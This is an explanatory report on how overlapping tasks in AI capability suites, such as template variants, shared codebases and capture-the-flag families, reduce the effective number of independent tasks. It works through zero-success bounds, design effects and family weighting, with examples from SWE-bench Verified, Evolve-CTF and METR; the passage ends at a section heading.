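# Overlapping tasks in AI capability suites and the effective number of independent tasks

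## What it means for the tasks in a suite to be independent

A capability suite is a set of tasks that evaluators run together to measure one capability of an AI model, such as repairing software or breaking into computer systems. When tasks overlap, the suite provides less evidence about what a model can and cannot do than readers usually infer from the number of tasks. Many suites contain groups of tasks that share a codebase, a decisive step in the solution or a template (a pattern that the suite's makers turn into several tasks by changing names, numbers or other details). A model that fails one task in such a group will often fail the rest for the same reason, so the later failures add little evidence. The effective number of tasks is the number of independent tasks that would give the same evidence as the suite. Several formulas for this number give different answers, partly because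 they measure different kinds of evidence.

Overlap is common in well-known suites. Qiu (2026) discusses SWE-bench Verified and GSM-Symbolic in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair with 500 tasks, all from 12 Python code repositories. GSM-Symbolic turns each of its grade-school mathematics templates into many problems.

An attempt is one run of a model on one task, and in these suites it ends in a pass or a fail. An outcome matrix is a table of these results, with one row per task and one column per model. The models in the columns form the panel. The public SWE-bench Verified results that Qiu analysed would fill a matrix of 500 rows and 129 columns. A column often represents a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues,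 2026) labels each result by task, model and scaffold.

A suite might contain 40 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. The tasks fall into 8 task families of 5, and the members of a family share a template, codebase, subtask or solution step. Suppose a model attempts each task once and fails all 40, so its column in the outcome matrix holds 40 zeros. How often might it still succeed on tasks like these?

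### The zero-success bound

The observed success rate is 0%, so the textbook margin of error is also zero. That margin is calculated from the standard error √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the resulting interval has no width, which wrongly suggests certainty. A model that solves 2% of such tasks would fail all of 40 independent ones about 45% of the time.

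A direct calculation does better. Let p be the model's success rate over the wider set of tasks that the claim is about. The chance of failing one task drawn at random from that set is 1 − p, and the chance of failing n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises. The zero-success bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

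If the true success rate were higher than the bound, the model would fail every task less than 5% of the time. A 99% confidence bound uses 0.01 instead of 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 1 − e^(−3/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when no cases of a suspected side effect occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and the capture-the-flag example shows why.

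| Independent tasks, all failed | Zero-success bound (95%) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |

The failures rule out success rates above 7.2% if they count as 40 independent tasks, but only rates above 31.2% if they count as 8, one for each family. Someone who takes the first figure as a sign that the model is nearly harmless might not conclude the same from the second.

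The method used to calculate the bound matters much less than whether the suite counts as 40 tasks or 8. The exact two-sided interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide, puts the upper limit at 8.8% for 40 tasks and 36.9% for 8. They favour a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which gives one-sided limits of 7.0% and 28.3%. Under either method, going from 40 tasks to 8 multiplies the limit by about four.

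### Repeating a task and adding a task

Suppose the evaluators run each of the 40 tasks ten times and the model fails all 400 attempts. Putting n = 400 into the formula gives a bound of 0.75%, but that figure is wrong for a claim about capture-the-flag tasks in general. If a model always solves 7% of such tasks and never solves the others, the chance that 40 tasks drawn at random include none it can solve is 0.93^40, or 5.5%, however many times each task is repeated.

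Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general account. He treats a suite's questions as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on a question then has two sources of variation: some questions are harder for the model than others, and the model may answer the same question differently on different tries. With n independent questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

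(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

More attempts per question shrink only the second term in the bracket, while more questions shrink the whole variance. In Miller's worked case, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, going from one attempt to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as separate questions, because that breaks the assumption of independent draws.

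Running near-duplicate tasks is almost the same as repeating one task, because the result on one nearly determines the results on the others. If a family contains five copies of one puzzle with different file names, five failures give an evaluator about as much information as five failed attempts at a single puzzle. Miller makes the same point about groups of related questions. A group counts as one observation when its scores are perfectly correlated, and each question counts in full when the scores are uncorrelated.

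### Independence and the target population

Two tasks are independent, for a given model, when knowing the result on one doesn't change the probability of passing the other. In symbols, P(fail both) = P(fail the first) × P(fail the second). These probabilities depend on what could have turned out differently, as well as on the tasks themselves.

The same model and tasks can give independent or dependent results, depending on the set of tasks the results are meant to represent, called the target population. If the two tasks are fixed, the model has some chance of solving each, and one result doesn't affect the other as long as the runs share no memory or other state. This holds even if both puzzles came from the same template. The results can be dependent when the choice of tasks also varies. Suppose the suite's makers pick a family at random from a large collection and take two tasks from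 it, and the model always solves the tasks in half of the families and never solves those in the other half. The chance of failing each task is 1/2, and the chance of failing both is also 1/2, whereas independence would require 1/4.

Economists have argued for decades about a closely related problem called clustering. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) rejects the common view that correlation within groups is by itself a reason to widen the margin of error. The paper is about the effects of treatments, such as the effect of college attendance on earnings, but it makes this point with a plain average, and the point also applies to test scores. If a researcher samples units at random from the population of interest, ordinary sampling theory gives the right margin of error, however similar the members of a group are. An adjustment for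 grouped sampling is needed when the researcher first picks some of the groups and then samples only within those. In the paper's formulas, the extra variance is multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the probability that any given group enters the sample, so it disappears when every group is included (q = 1).

The data cannot show whether the groups in a study are the only ones or a sample from a larger set, so a researcher has to know this from elsewhere. In an earlier draft under the same title, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups, with an effect of +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half, and repeatedly drew 1% of the units at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, about seven times larger, and its intervals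 contained the true effect every time, so they were much wider than necessary. If the same 100 groups had been randomly selected from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been the correct one. Abadie, Athey and colleagues write that "both standard errors are correct, but for different estimands" (the quantities being estimated).

AI evaluators now make the same distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly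 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the other half. Its score is exactly 50% on every run, so the score has no sampling error as a measure of performance on those problems. The textbook formula would still give a standard error of about 8 points for a 40-task version, which would be about right for a claim about new problems drawn independently from the same source. Ye also cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues on code evaluations with repeated runs, where a single pooled interval was about twice too wide for the fixed problems and about twice too narrow for new ones.

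Qiu measured how much this matters in real suites by assembling many versions of a 100-problem GSM-Symbolic test and recording how much a small mathematics model's score varied across versions. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each test had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 when it had ten variants from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so on the 10-template tests it contained the score over the full pool of problems only 51% of the time.

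Qiu got a milder result on SWE-bench Verified, where his budget was 40 tasks. One of his layouts, 5 tasks from each of 8 repositories, has the same shape as the capture-the-flag suite. Its scores varied 0.96 times as much as scores from 40 tasks picked at random. This is partly because repositories differ from one another much less than templates do. It is also because only 10 repositories have at least 5 tasks, so a draw of 8 includes most of them, which multiplies the variance between repositories by 1 − 8/10. That reduction applies because Qiu was estimating the score over the benchmark's own 500 tasks. It would not apply to a claim about software repair in repositories outside the benchmark.

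### What the forty failures are evidence about

The 7.2% bound holds for the 40 capture-the-flag tasks themselves, however much they overlap. Let p₁ to p₄₀ be the model's chances of solving them, with average p̄. The probability of failing all 40 in separate attempts is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, which is at most (1 − p̄)^40 because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean. So if the average were above 7.2%, the probability of 40 failures would have been below 5%. Repeated attempts also count in full for this average, so 400 failures would lower its bound to 0.75%. The 7.2% bound also applies to new tasks drawn in equal proportion from the same 8 families, provided the 5 tasks in each family are random draws from it.

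Independence can no longer be assumed once the claim extends to families outside the suite. The suite then provides a sample of 8 families, with 5 tasks from each. If the tasks in a family always succeed or fail together, the failures amount to 8 independent results and the bound is 31.2%. If sharing a template makes no difference to the results, the count is 40 and the bound is 7.2%.

A claim about security puzzles the model has never attempted requires some assumed link between those puzzles and the ones it has attempted. Treating the task families as a random sample from a larger population is about the most generous assumption available. Nobody actually draws tasks at random from a list of all possible puzzles, and Miller describes his own target population as hypothetical and infinite. If the suite's makers chose families for convenience, the true uncertainty is larger than either bound,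 and counting tasks cannot show how much larger.

A claim based on a suite can extend to other conditions, such as new scaffolds, as well as to new tasks. Hardy and colleagues argue that reliability belongs to the combination of the thing measured, the conditions over which the result should generalise and the design of the evaluation, "not to a benchmark alone". In the agent benchmarks they studied, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the evaluations had used so few scaffolds. All forty failures in the example come from one scaffold, and if that scaffold lacks a tool the model needs, the failures share a cause across every family.

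An evaluator who reports that a model lacks the skill to solve capture-the-flag tasks is making a claim about puzzles from families other than those of the 40 tested. For that claim, the right count of independent tasks is between 8 and 40 if the families are unrelated to one another. Where it falls in that range depends on how similar the results within a family are and on what the count is meant to measure.

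## How tasks overlap, and whether overlapping tasks are solved together

The number of independent results in the 40 capture-the-flag failures depends on how often tasks in the same family fail together. Tasks can share anything from a programming library to the whole solution, and some kinds of overlap matter far more than others. The table lists seven kinds.

| Kind of overlap | What the tasks have in common | Example |
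|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Everything | Two entries for one software flaw |
| One template, changed details | The form of the problem and the method | A maths word problem with new names and numbers |
| Rewritten variants | The solution, behind a different appearance | A vulnerable program with its variables renamed |
| Difficulty ladder | The goal, at several levels of difficulty | A 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword |
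| Shared codebase | The software that the model works on | Two bugs in the Django web framework |
| Shared decisive step | One hard step in every solution | Two puzzles that both require RSA decryption |
| Subtasks of one chain | Each subtask needs the result of the one before | Finding a flaw, then exploiting it |

A pair of tasks can overlap in more than one way. Two bugs in the same program may also need the same fix.

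### The shared part and the part that stops the model

A model tends to fail two tasks together when the part they share is the part it can't do. Suppose every task in a family needs the same step, plus some work of its own. The model can do the shared step in a proportion s of families. In those families, it completes the rest of each task with probability a, independently of the other tasks, so its overall pass rate is s × a.

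The within-family correlation, written ρ, is 0 if two tasks from one family are no more alike in their results than two tasks from different families. It is 1 if they always have the same result. In this example,

ρ = a(1 − s) / (1 − sa).

Suppose a model can do the decisive step in half of the families and then finishes the rest of the work 90% of the time. It passes 45% of tasks, and ρ is 0.82. After failing one task in a family, it fails the next one 92% of the time, compared with 55% for a task from a new family. A second model can do the step in 90% of families but finishes the rest only half the time. It also passes 45% of tasks, but ρ is 0.09. Failing one task raises its chance of failing the next in that family only from 55% to 59%. An evaluator who knew only the pass rate and which tasks share a step couldn't tell these two models apart.

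### Duplicates, templates and rewritten variants

Exact duplicates usually enter a suite by accident. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a security benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from flaws in open-source programs. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until something crashes. The same flaw can crash a program in several ways, so the team removed entries that shared a fix or whose crash reports pointed to similar logic.

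A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on another, so its results on two duplicates can differ. In Miller's worked example, where success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts at the same question have a correlation of 1/3. Two different tasks from one family will normally be less alike than two copies of one task, so the model's consistency across runs limits how high ρ can go. A model with no chance of solving a task is perfectly consistent because it fails every copy.

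Tasks from one template can behave almost like duplicates, as Qiu's GSM-Symbolic scores suggest. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found something similar in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly. Three of its 20 categories cover simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, and scores in these categories had correlations of up to 0.84 across 109 models. Correlations between individual questions are probably lower, because luck on single questions largely cancels out in a category's average.

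*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) compares its rewritten security puzzles with the template tasks in Turbulence, an earlier set of coding problems that Honarvar also worked on. Problems in a Turbulence group are about equally difficult but need different solutions, whereas rewrites of the same puzzle share a solution but differ greatly in difficulty. A model that fails the original puzzle will therefore probably fail the harder rewrites too, but failing a heavily rewritten version is weak evidence that it would fail the original.

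### Ladders and chains

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, sorts many of its tasks into families. One family asks for a crossword puzzle, with a 3×3 grid in one task and a 5×5 grid in another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write that performance within families is correlated, so they give each task in a large family less weight.

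On a perfectly ordered ladder, a model that failed one rung would fail every harder one. Five rungs would then allow only 6 patterns of results, from none solved to all solved, whereas five independent tasks allow 32. Real ladders are less strictly ordered, because a model that succeeds only on some runs will occasionally pass a harder rung and fail an easier one.

A model that fails the 3×3 crossword will probably fail the 5×5 one, but a model that fails the 5×5 may still solve the 3×3. If the tasks in each capture-the-flag family were ordered by difficulty in the same way, failing all five would be little more evidence of the model's limits than failing the easiest. Failing the hardest would be weaker evidence, because the model might still solve the easier ones.

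CyberGym offers each task at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the model gets only the program's code and has to find a flaw in it. The main setting adds a written description of the flaw, the next level adds a record of where the program crashed, and the easiest level adds the fix and the repaired code. Running all four levels would produce 6,028 results about only 1,507 flaws.

The subtasks of a chain belong to a single piece of work. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a related benchmark, covers three stages: finding a flaw, producing an input that triggers it and writing a patch. If the model has to build on its own earlier results, failing to find the flaw usually means failing the later stages too. Scoring the stages as separate tasks would then produce three failures with one cause. The stages' results are much less closely linked if the evaluator gives the model a correct result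 at the start of each stage. The stages are then separate tasks on one codebase, and a model that can't find a flaw might still be able to patch it.

### Tasks on one codebase

Overlap is easiest to count when tasks involve the same software, because most suites list their sources. SWE-bench Verified is the most lopsided example. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on strengthening the benchmark's tests, 231 of the 500 tasks (46%) come from Django, 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, and 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The plotting library seaborn supplies 2 and the web framework Flask 1. Two tasks picked at random have a 26% chance of sharing a repository, and in more than four fifths of the pairs that share one, both tasks come from Django.

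Security suites tend to draw on more codebases. CyberGym's tasks come from 188 projects, an average of 8 per project, and the 920 flaws in *CyberGym-E2E* come from 139, an average of 6.6. Even when the average is low, a few codebases can supply many of the tasks. *SIExBench* (2026) has 161 tasks on repairing flaws that expose sensitive information, drawn from 64 repositories, an average of 2.5 each. Six of those repositories supply 71 of the tasks, while 40 supply one each.

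There is less evidence that agents tend to solve or fail tasks on the same codebase together. Qiu's repository-based samples of SWE-bench Verified showed little sign of this. Sha and Zhao split the variation in 134 agents' results on the same benchmark into uncorrelated components. The largest component follows each agent's overall solve rate almost exactly, and the one that separates Django tasks from Sphinx tasks accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

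A study of training is consistent with this. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, wrote three new kinds of task on the Django codebase: generating a missing method, completing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They then tested public models already trained on records of agents fixing issues like those in SWE-bench. Most had not improved on the new tasks, although they should have if the training had made them better at working in a codebase like Django's. Models that the team trained on one of the three kinds of task did not improve on the other two either. The study measured gains from training, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a single model passes or fails overlapping tasks together, but it does suggest that knowledge of the codebase wasn't the main thing holding the models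 back.

Sha and Zhao also give an example that points the other way. The agent ranked second overall on SWE-bench Verified solved 12 of the 22 tasks from astropy, an astronomy library (54.5%), while the agent ranked third solved 17 (77.3%). They picked this case to show how large such reversals can be, and with only 22 tasks, much of the gap could be chance.

Tasks from the same codebase can still fail together because of a set-up problem. For example, if an agent's scaffold could not start Django's test environment, the agent might fail all 231 Django tasks regardless of its skill at fixing bugs.

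### The Evolve-CTF experiment

Honarvar and colleagues created families of tasks whose solutions are the same by design. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, takes a capture-the-flag puzzle written in Python and changes the code without changing what the program does, so its weakness and the way to exploit it stay the same. Some versions rename parts of the program, some add code or comments that have no effect, and some combine several additions. A separate obfuscation tool then makes the code much harder to read. Counting the original, each puzzle has 24 versions, half of them obfuscated.

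Honarvar and colleagues first tried four models on the 38 puzzles with Python solutions in two public suites, Cybench and Intercode. All four models could solve 21 of the puzzles, and they almost never solved the rest. The researchers kept only the solvable puzzles, since they would learn little from making a puzzle harder if the models already failed it, and dropped five of these for technical reasons. This left 2 puzzles from Cybench and 14 from Intercode.

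The experiment covered 9 models, 4 of which were also run with a high reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version 5 times, with up to three guesses at the flag and a budget of 200,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. That makes 24,960 attempts, or 1,040 for each way of rewriting the puzzles.

| Version of the 16 puzzles | Success rate |
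|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| One type of addition | 88.5–97.0% |
| Renamed, with one type of addition | 81.2–96.1% |
| Combined additions | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with combined additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated (12 versions) | 22.9–28.8% |

The 1,040 attempts behind each figure carried much less information than 1,040 independent ones would have. The 90% interval for the combined additions runs from 58.9% to 69.2%, about twice as wide as 1,040 independent attempts would give and about as wide as 235 would give. Repeated runs of one model on one puzzle tend to agree, which would explain most of the lost information.

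#### Why success rates near 100% hide correlation

The results on the original puzzles cannot show whether models fail related tasks together, because there were too few failures. Each original received 65 attempts, and a 98% success rate means a little more than one failure per puzzle. This was predictable, because the puzzles were selected from those that models could already solve.

A large difference in difficulty also limits how strongly results on two tasks can correlate. Suppose models pass an original puzzle 98% of the time and a version with combined additions 64% of the time. The correlation cannot exceed 0.19, even if every failure on the original comes with a failure on the harder version. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two tasks test different things when one is much harder than the other.

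Success rates of 0% cause the same problem. If a model fails all 40 capture-the-flag tasks, its results contain no information about how the tasks correlate, so an evaluator has to estimate the correlation from another source.

#### A common obstacle across families

Nearly every model solved three of the 16 Intercode puzzles in every version, obfuscated or not, because solving them only requires running the supplied program. These three make up 18.75% of the attempts on each obfuscated version. If models solved all of them, their success rate on the other 13 puzzles was only about 5% to 12% after obfuscation.

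Those 13 puzzles need different exploits, and models solved nearly all of them in their original form. After obfuscation, models mostly failed them because each one first required recovering readable code. Sorting the experiment's 384 tasks by original puzzle gives 16 families of 24, but the obfuscated versions of the 13 puzzles also form a group that cuts across those families.

A suite with one obfuscated task from each of these 13 puzzles would contain 13 families, yet a model missing one skill could fail almost all of them. The estimate that the capture-the-flag suite is equivalent to 8 to 40 independent tasks assumed that its 8 families were unrelated. If all 8 shared an obstacle like this one, the true figure could be below 8.

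The token budget was another shared obstacle. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures happened because the model used up its 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues compared two attempts by a DeepSeek model on one obfuscated puzzle. In the successful attempt, the model quickly recovered the code and solved the puzzle. In the other, an early programming mistake led it to waste much of its budget, and it ran out of tokens before finishing. A larger budget might have turned some of these failures into successes, which would have changed how strongly the results correlated.

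### What an evaluator can learn from labels

Suite designers often have to rely on descriptions of their tasks, because they don't yet have results from many models. The descriptions can be inconsistent even within one paper. Honarvar and colleagues write that the challenges in existing benchmarks such as Cybench and Intercode "are all independent tasks". They seem to mean that the puzzles are separate pieces of work, unlike their own families of rewritten puzzles. But their table of the 16 puzzles gives the same description of the solution for the five Intercode challenges numbered 30 to 34. The table has only 12 different descriptions, and two of those involve RSA decryption.

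The suite has 11, 12 or 16 kinds of puzzle, depending on how finely an evaluator reads the descriptions. The table also sorts the puzzles into three broad categories, which Honarvar and colleagues intended only as a visual aid. Challenges 30 to 34 share a description, which is a good reason to suspect that models solve or fail them together, but the near-perfect success rates on the originals can't confirm it.

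Tasks with similar labels can also have nearly unrelated results. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python programming tasks that use libraries (ready-made packages of code). Sha and Zhao compared pairs of these tasks using results from 153 models. For each pair, they calculated the number of libraries the tasks shared as a fraction of all the libraries either used, and how strongly the tasks' pass and fail results correlated across the models. The correlation between these two measures was only 0.06. Tasks that used exactly the same set of libraries had results about as varied as tasks picked at random.

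Sha and Zhao then considered library overlap along with the difference in difficulty between the tasks and the length of their solutions. Together, the three features explained only 10.6% of the variance in the correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the logical structure of each task, such as the algorithm it needs, but have not yet found a way to measure this directly.

The 10.6% figure probably understates how much the three features matter. With 153 models, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction, and the average size of the correlations between BigCodeBench tasks was 0.13. Much of the variance in those correlations is therefore random error, which no feature of the tasks could explain.

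Sha and Zhao also checked the result with the participation ratio, a measure of how many independent dimensions a set of results has, which a later section explains. The choice of library made little difference to how varied the results were. A sample of 100 tasks that all used pandas, a data analysis library, scored about 18, while 100 tasks from seven libraries scored about 19. The score fell to about 10 only when they deliberately picked the 100 tasks with the most similar results.

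This differs from the strong link between tasks from one GSM-Symbolic template because the tasks overlap in a different way. Problems made from one template share a method of solution, so a model that can't apply the method will fail most of them. Two tasks that use pandas share tools but may need quite different algorithms. In the calculation with s and a, s is probably high for BigCodeBench because most models that attempt it can use the library, so the difficulty lies in the rest of the task.

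Strong correlations can also appear between tasks with no obvious overlap. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge in 14 subjects. Sha and Zhao found an average correlation of 0.95 between models' scores in pairs of subjects, and 0.99 for mathematics and physics. Each subject score is again an average over many questions, and much of the correlation arises because stronger models do better in every subject. On SWE-bench, the average correlation between individual tasks was 0.27, about twice as large as on BigCodeBench. Sha and Zhao suggest that this is because every SWE-bench task follows the same routine of reading a bug report, finding the relevant code, editing it and running tests. The agents' overall ability may also explain part of the difference.

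They also warn that a high correlation doesn't prove that two tasks test the same ability. Each current model may happen to have both abilities or neither. A model with unusual training could have one without the other, so a correlation that has held for every model so far might not hold for the next one.

Labels are therefore most useful when they identify the whole solution, as with duplicates and templates, or a step where models are known to get stuck, and much less useful when they identify the setting, such as a library, a codebase or an academic subject. Tasks that share no label may still be linked by an obstacle the designer didn't think to label, such as unreadable code or a tight token budget.

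### Why evaluators still run variants

Because the 24 versions of a puzzle are so closely related, running all of them reveals little about how many kinds of security puzzle a model can solve. Honarvar and colleagues want to find out whether a model that solves a puzzle can reason about the code or relies on surface cues such as familiar variable names, and they state that their families are not meant to test new security skills. Reliance on surface cues is a concern because many capture-the-flag puzzles come from public competitions, and models may have seen them during training.

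Because the overlapping tasks have the same solution, any drop in the success rate beyond chance must come from the change in appearance. Renaming parts of the program lowered the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.3%, which suggests that the models didn't depend on the original names. With the combined additions, the success rate fell to 64.0%, and the models made 8,776 tool calls, compared with 4,440 on the originals. Most failures occurred because the models ran out of budget, so Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes made the tasks take more work but seldom led models to a wrong answer.

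This evidence about memorisation is limited because the experiment used only puzzles that several models could already solve easily, 14 from Intercode and 2 from Cybench. Memory would help most on puzzles that a model couldn't solve by reasoning, and the experiment left those out.

When a model has failed the original puzzle, harder rewrites add little, since an evaluator would already expect it to fail them. Versions of equal difficulty are more useful because they work like extra attempts. A model that solves a type of puzzle one time in five will fail a single version 80% of the time, but five in a row only 33% of the time. Five failures are therefore better evidence than one that the model can't solve that type of puzzle.

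## Counting by task family

The simplest effective number is a count of independent tasks calculated from the within-family correlation ρ. It is between 8 and 40 for the capture-the-flag suite. The method comes from survey statistics, where researchers often interview several people from the same household or village and learn less than they would from as many unrelated people. For a suite, the effective number measures how precisely the average score estimates a model's success rate over a larger population of task families.

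### The variance of an average score

A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and σ² is the variance of one result. The suite has F families of m tasks each, for a total of n = Fm tasks. If the suite's makers draw the families independently, results from different families are uncorrelated, and two results from the same family have covariance ρσ².

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The n results contribute nσ². Each result has m − 1 partners in its own family, so the pairs contribute n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average score:

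(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The average of k independent tasks has a variance of σ²/k. The two variances are equal when k is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In the capture-the-flag suite, n is 40 and m is 5.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.09 | 1.4 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13.3 |
| 0.82 | 4.3 | 9 |
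| 1 | 5 | 8 |

The values 0.09 and 0.82 come from the two imaginary models in the previous section, which both passed 45% of tasks. The suite is equivalent to about 29 independent tasks for the first model and about 9 for the second, so the effective number depends on the model as well as the suite.

The effective number falls fastest when ρ is small. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 cuts it from 40 to 28.6, while raising ρ from 0.9 to 1 only cuts it from 8.7 to 8. The formula also works when some pairs of tasks in a family are more alike than others, as on a difficulty ladder, if ρ is the average correlation over all the pairs within families.

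### New families and new variants

The same variance can also be written as

σ² × (ρ/F + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding variants to existing families increases n but not F, so it shrinks only the second term of the variance. However many variants the makers add, the variance stays above ρσ²/F, and the effective number of tasks stays below F/ρ. With 8 families and a ρ of 0.5, that limit is 16.

When ρ is 0.5, the suite has an effective number of 13.3 independent tasks. Doubling it to 80 tasks by writing five more variants for every family raises the effective number only to 14.5. Adding one new family of 5 tasks instead raises it to 15.0. Putting the 40 extra tasks into 8 new families doubles it to 26.7.

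A family of m tasks counts as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. When ρ is 0.5, five tasks count as 1.67 and six count as 1.71, so the sixth adds about 0.05, whereas a task from a new family adds 1.

Variants are still often worth writing because they take little effort. If starting a new family takes c times as much effort as adding one variant, then for a fixed total effort, the variance is lowest when each family has about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) tasks. If c is 9, that means 3 tasks per family when ρ is 0.5 and 9 when ρ is 0.1.

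These limits apply only to claims that extend beyond the suite's 8 families, because the ρ/F term disappears when a claim covers only those 8.

### Families of unequal size

Most real suites have families of different sizes. If every task counts equally towards the score, the formula still holds with m replaced by the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. This is the average size of a randomly chosen task's family, which is larger than the ordinary average family size because larger families contain more tasks.

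Suppose the 40 puzzles came from one family of 19 and seven families of 3. There are still 8 families with an average size of 5, but the adjusted size is 10.6. At a ρ of 0.5, the effective number falls from 13.3 to 6.9, and at a ρ of 1 it is 3.8. Both 6.9 and 3.8 are below the number of families because one family supplies nearly half of the score.

SWE-bench Verified's tasks are spread less evenly, and its adjusted family size is about 129 if each repository counts as a family. A ρ of only 0.01 would then make its 500 tasks equivalent to about 220 independent ones for a claim about software repair in other repositories. Qiu's samples, with 5 tasks per repository, showed little sign of correlation, but a ρ of 0.01 would have raised their variance by only 4%.

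Evaluators can recover some of the lost precision by giving tasks in large families less weight. The average score of a family of m tasks has a variance of σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, where σ² is the variance of a single task's score and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same family. Independent averages are combined most precisely when each is weighted by the inverse of its variance. Splitting a family's weight equally among its tasks then gives each task a weight proportional to 1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). All tasks count equally when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1 each task's weight is proportional to 1/m, so every family counts once.

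An evaluator who doesn't know ρ still has to choose a weight. The table shows the effective number of tasks for the suite with one family of 19 tasks and seven families of 3.

| Weight of each task | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 | 20.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 1/√m | 34.0 | 24.3 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| 1/m | 26.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 | 8 |
| Best for that ρ | 40 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 8 |

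The square-root weight is a reasonable compromise. It is nearly the best choice when ρ is 0.1, and it never does as badly as equal weights do when ρ is high.

It is exactly right when 1/√m equals 1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which gives

ρ = (√m − 1)/(m − 1) = 1/(√m + 1).

For a suite that mixes single tasks with families of size m, the square-root weight is optimal when ρ is 0.41 for pairs, 0.33 for families of 4, 0.25 for families of 9 and 0.18 for families of 20, so no single value of ρ makes it optimal for all these sizes.

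Weighting can also change what the score measures. If the largest family is the easiest, reducing its weight lowers the average score. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the claim is about a typical task or a typical family before choosing weights to improve precision.

### How METR handles task families

METR uses the square-root weight to calculate time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to a March 2026 METR analysis, the suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each, and each model typically attempts every task 8 times.

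METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, weighting each task by 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 20 tasks therefore has about 4.5 times the influence of a single-task family, instead of the 20 times it would have without weights.

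The derivation for average scores applies only roughly here, because METR fits a curve instead of taking an average. The curve already accounts for task length, so the relevant ρ is the similarity that remains. For example, two crossword tasks might both be harder for models than their length suggests.

METR's published account gives no estimate of ρ. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.7, but that is the correlation between different models' performance across the tasks. A researcher could estimate ρ from METR's public results.

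The possible effect differs greatly across the suite. The original version had 97 software tasks from HCAST, in 46 families, and 66 very short tasks from SWAA, in only 5 families. At a ρ of 0.5, the HCAST tasks would count as at most 62 independent tasks, and the SWAA tasks as at most 9.

METR found that removing the weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues also tried equal weights and weights of 1/m, and time horizons grew at much the same rate. These checks show that the choice of weights has little effect on the estimates, but they don't measure how uncertain the estimates are.

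#### Resampling families, then tasks, then attempts

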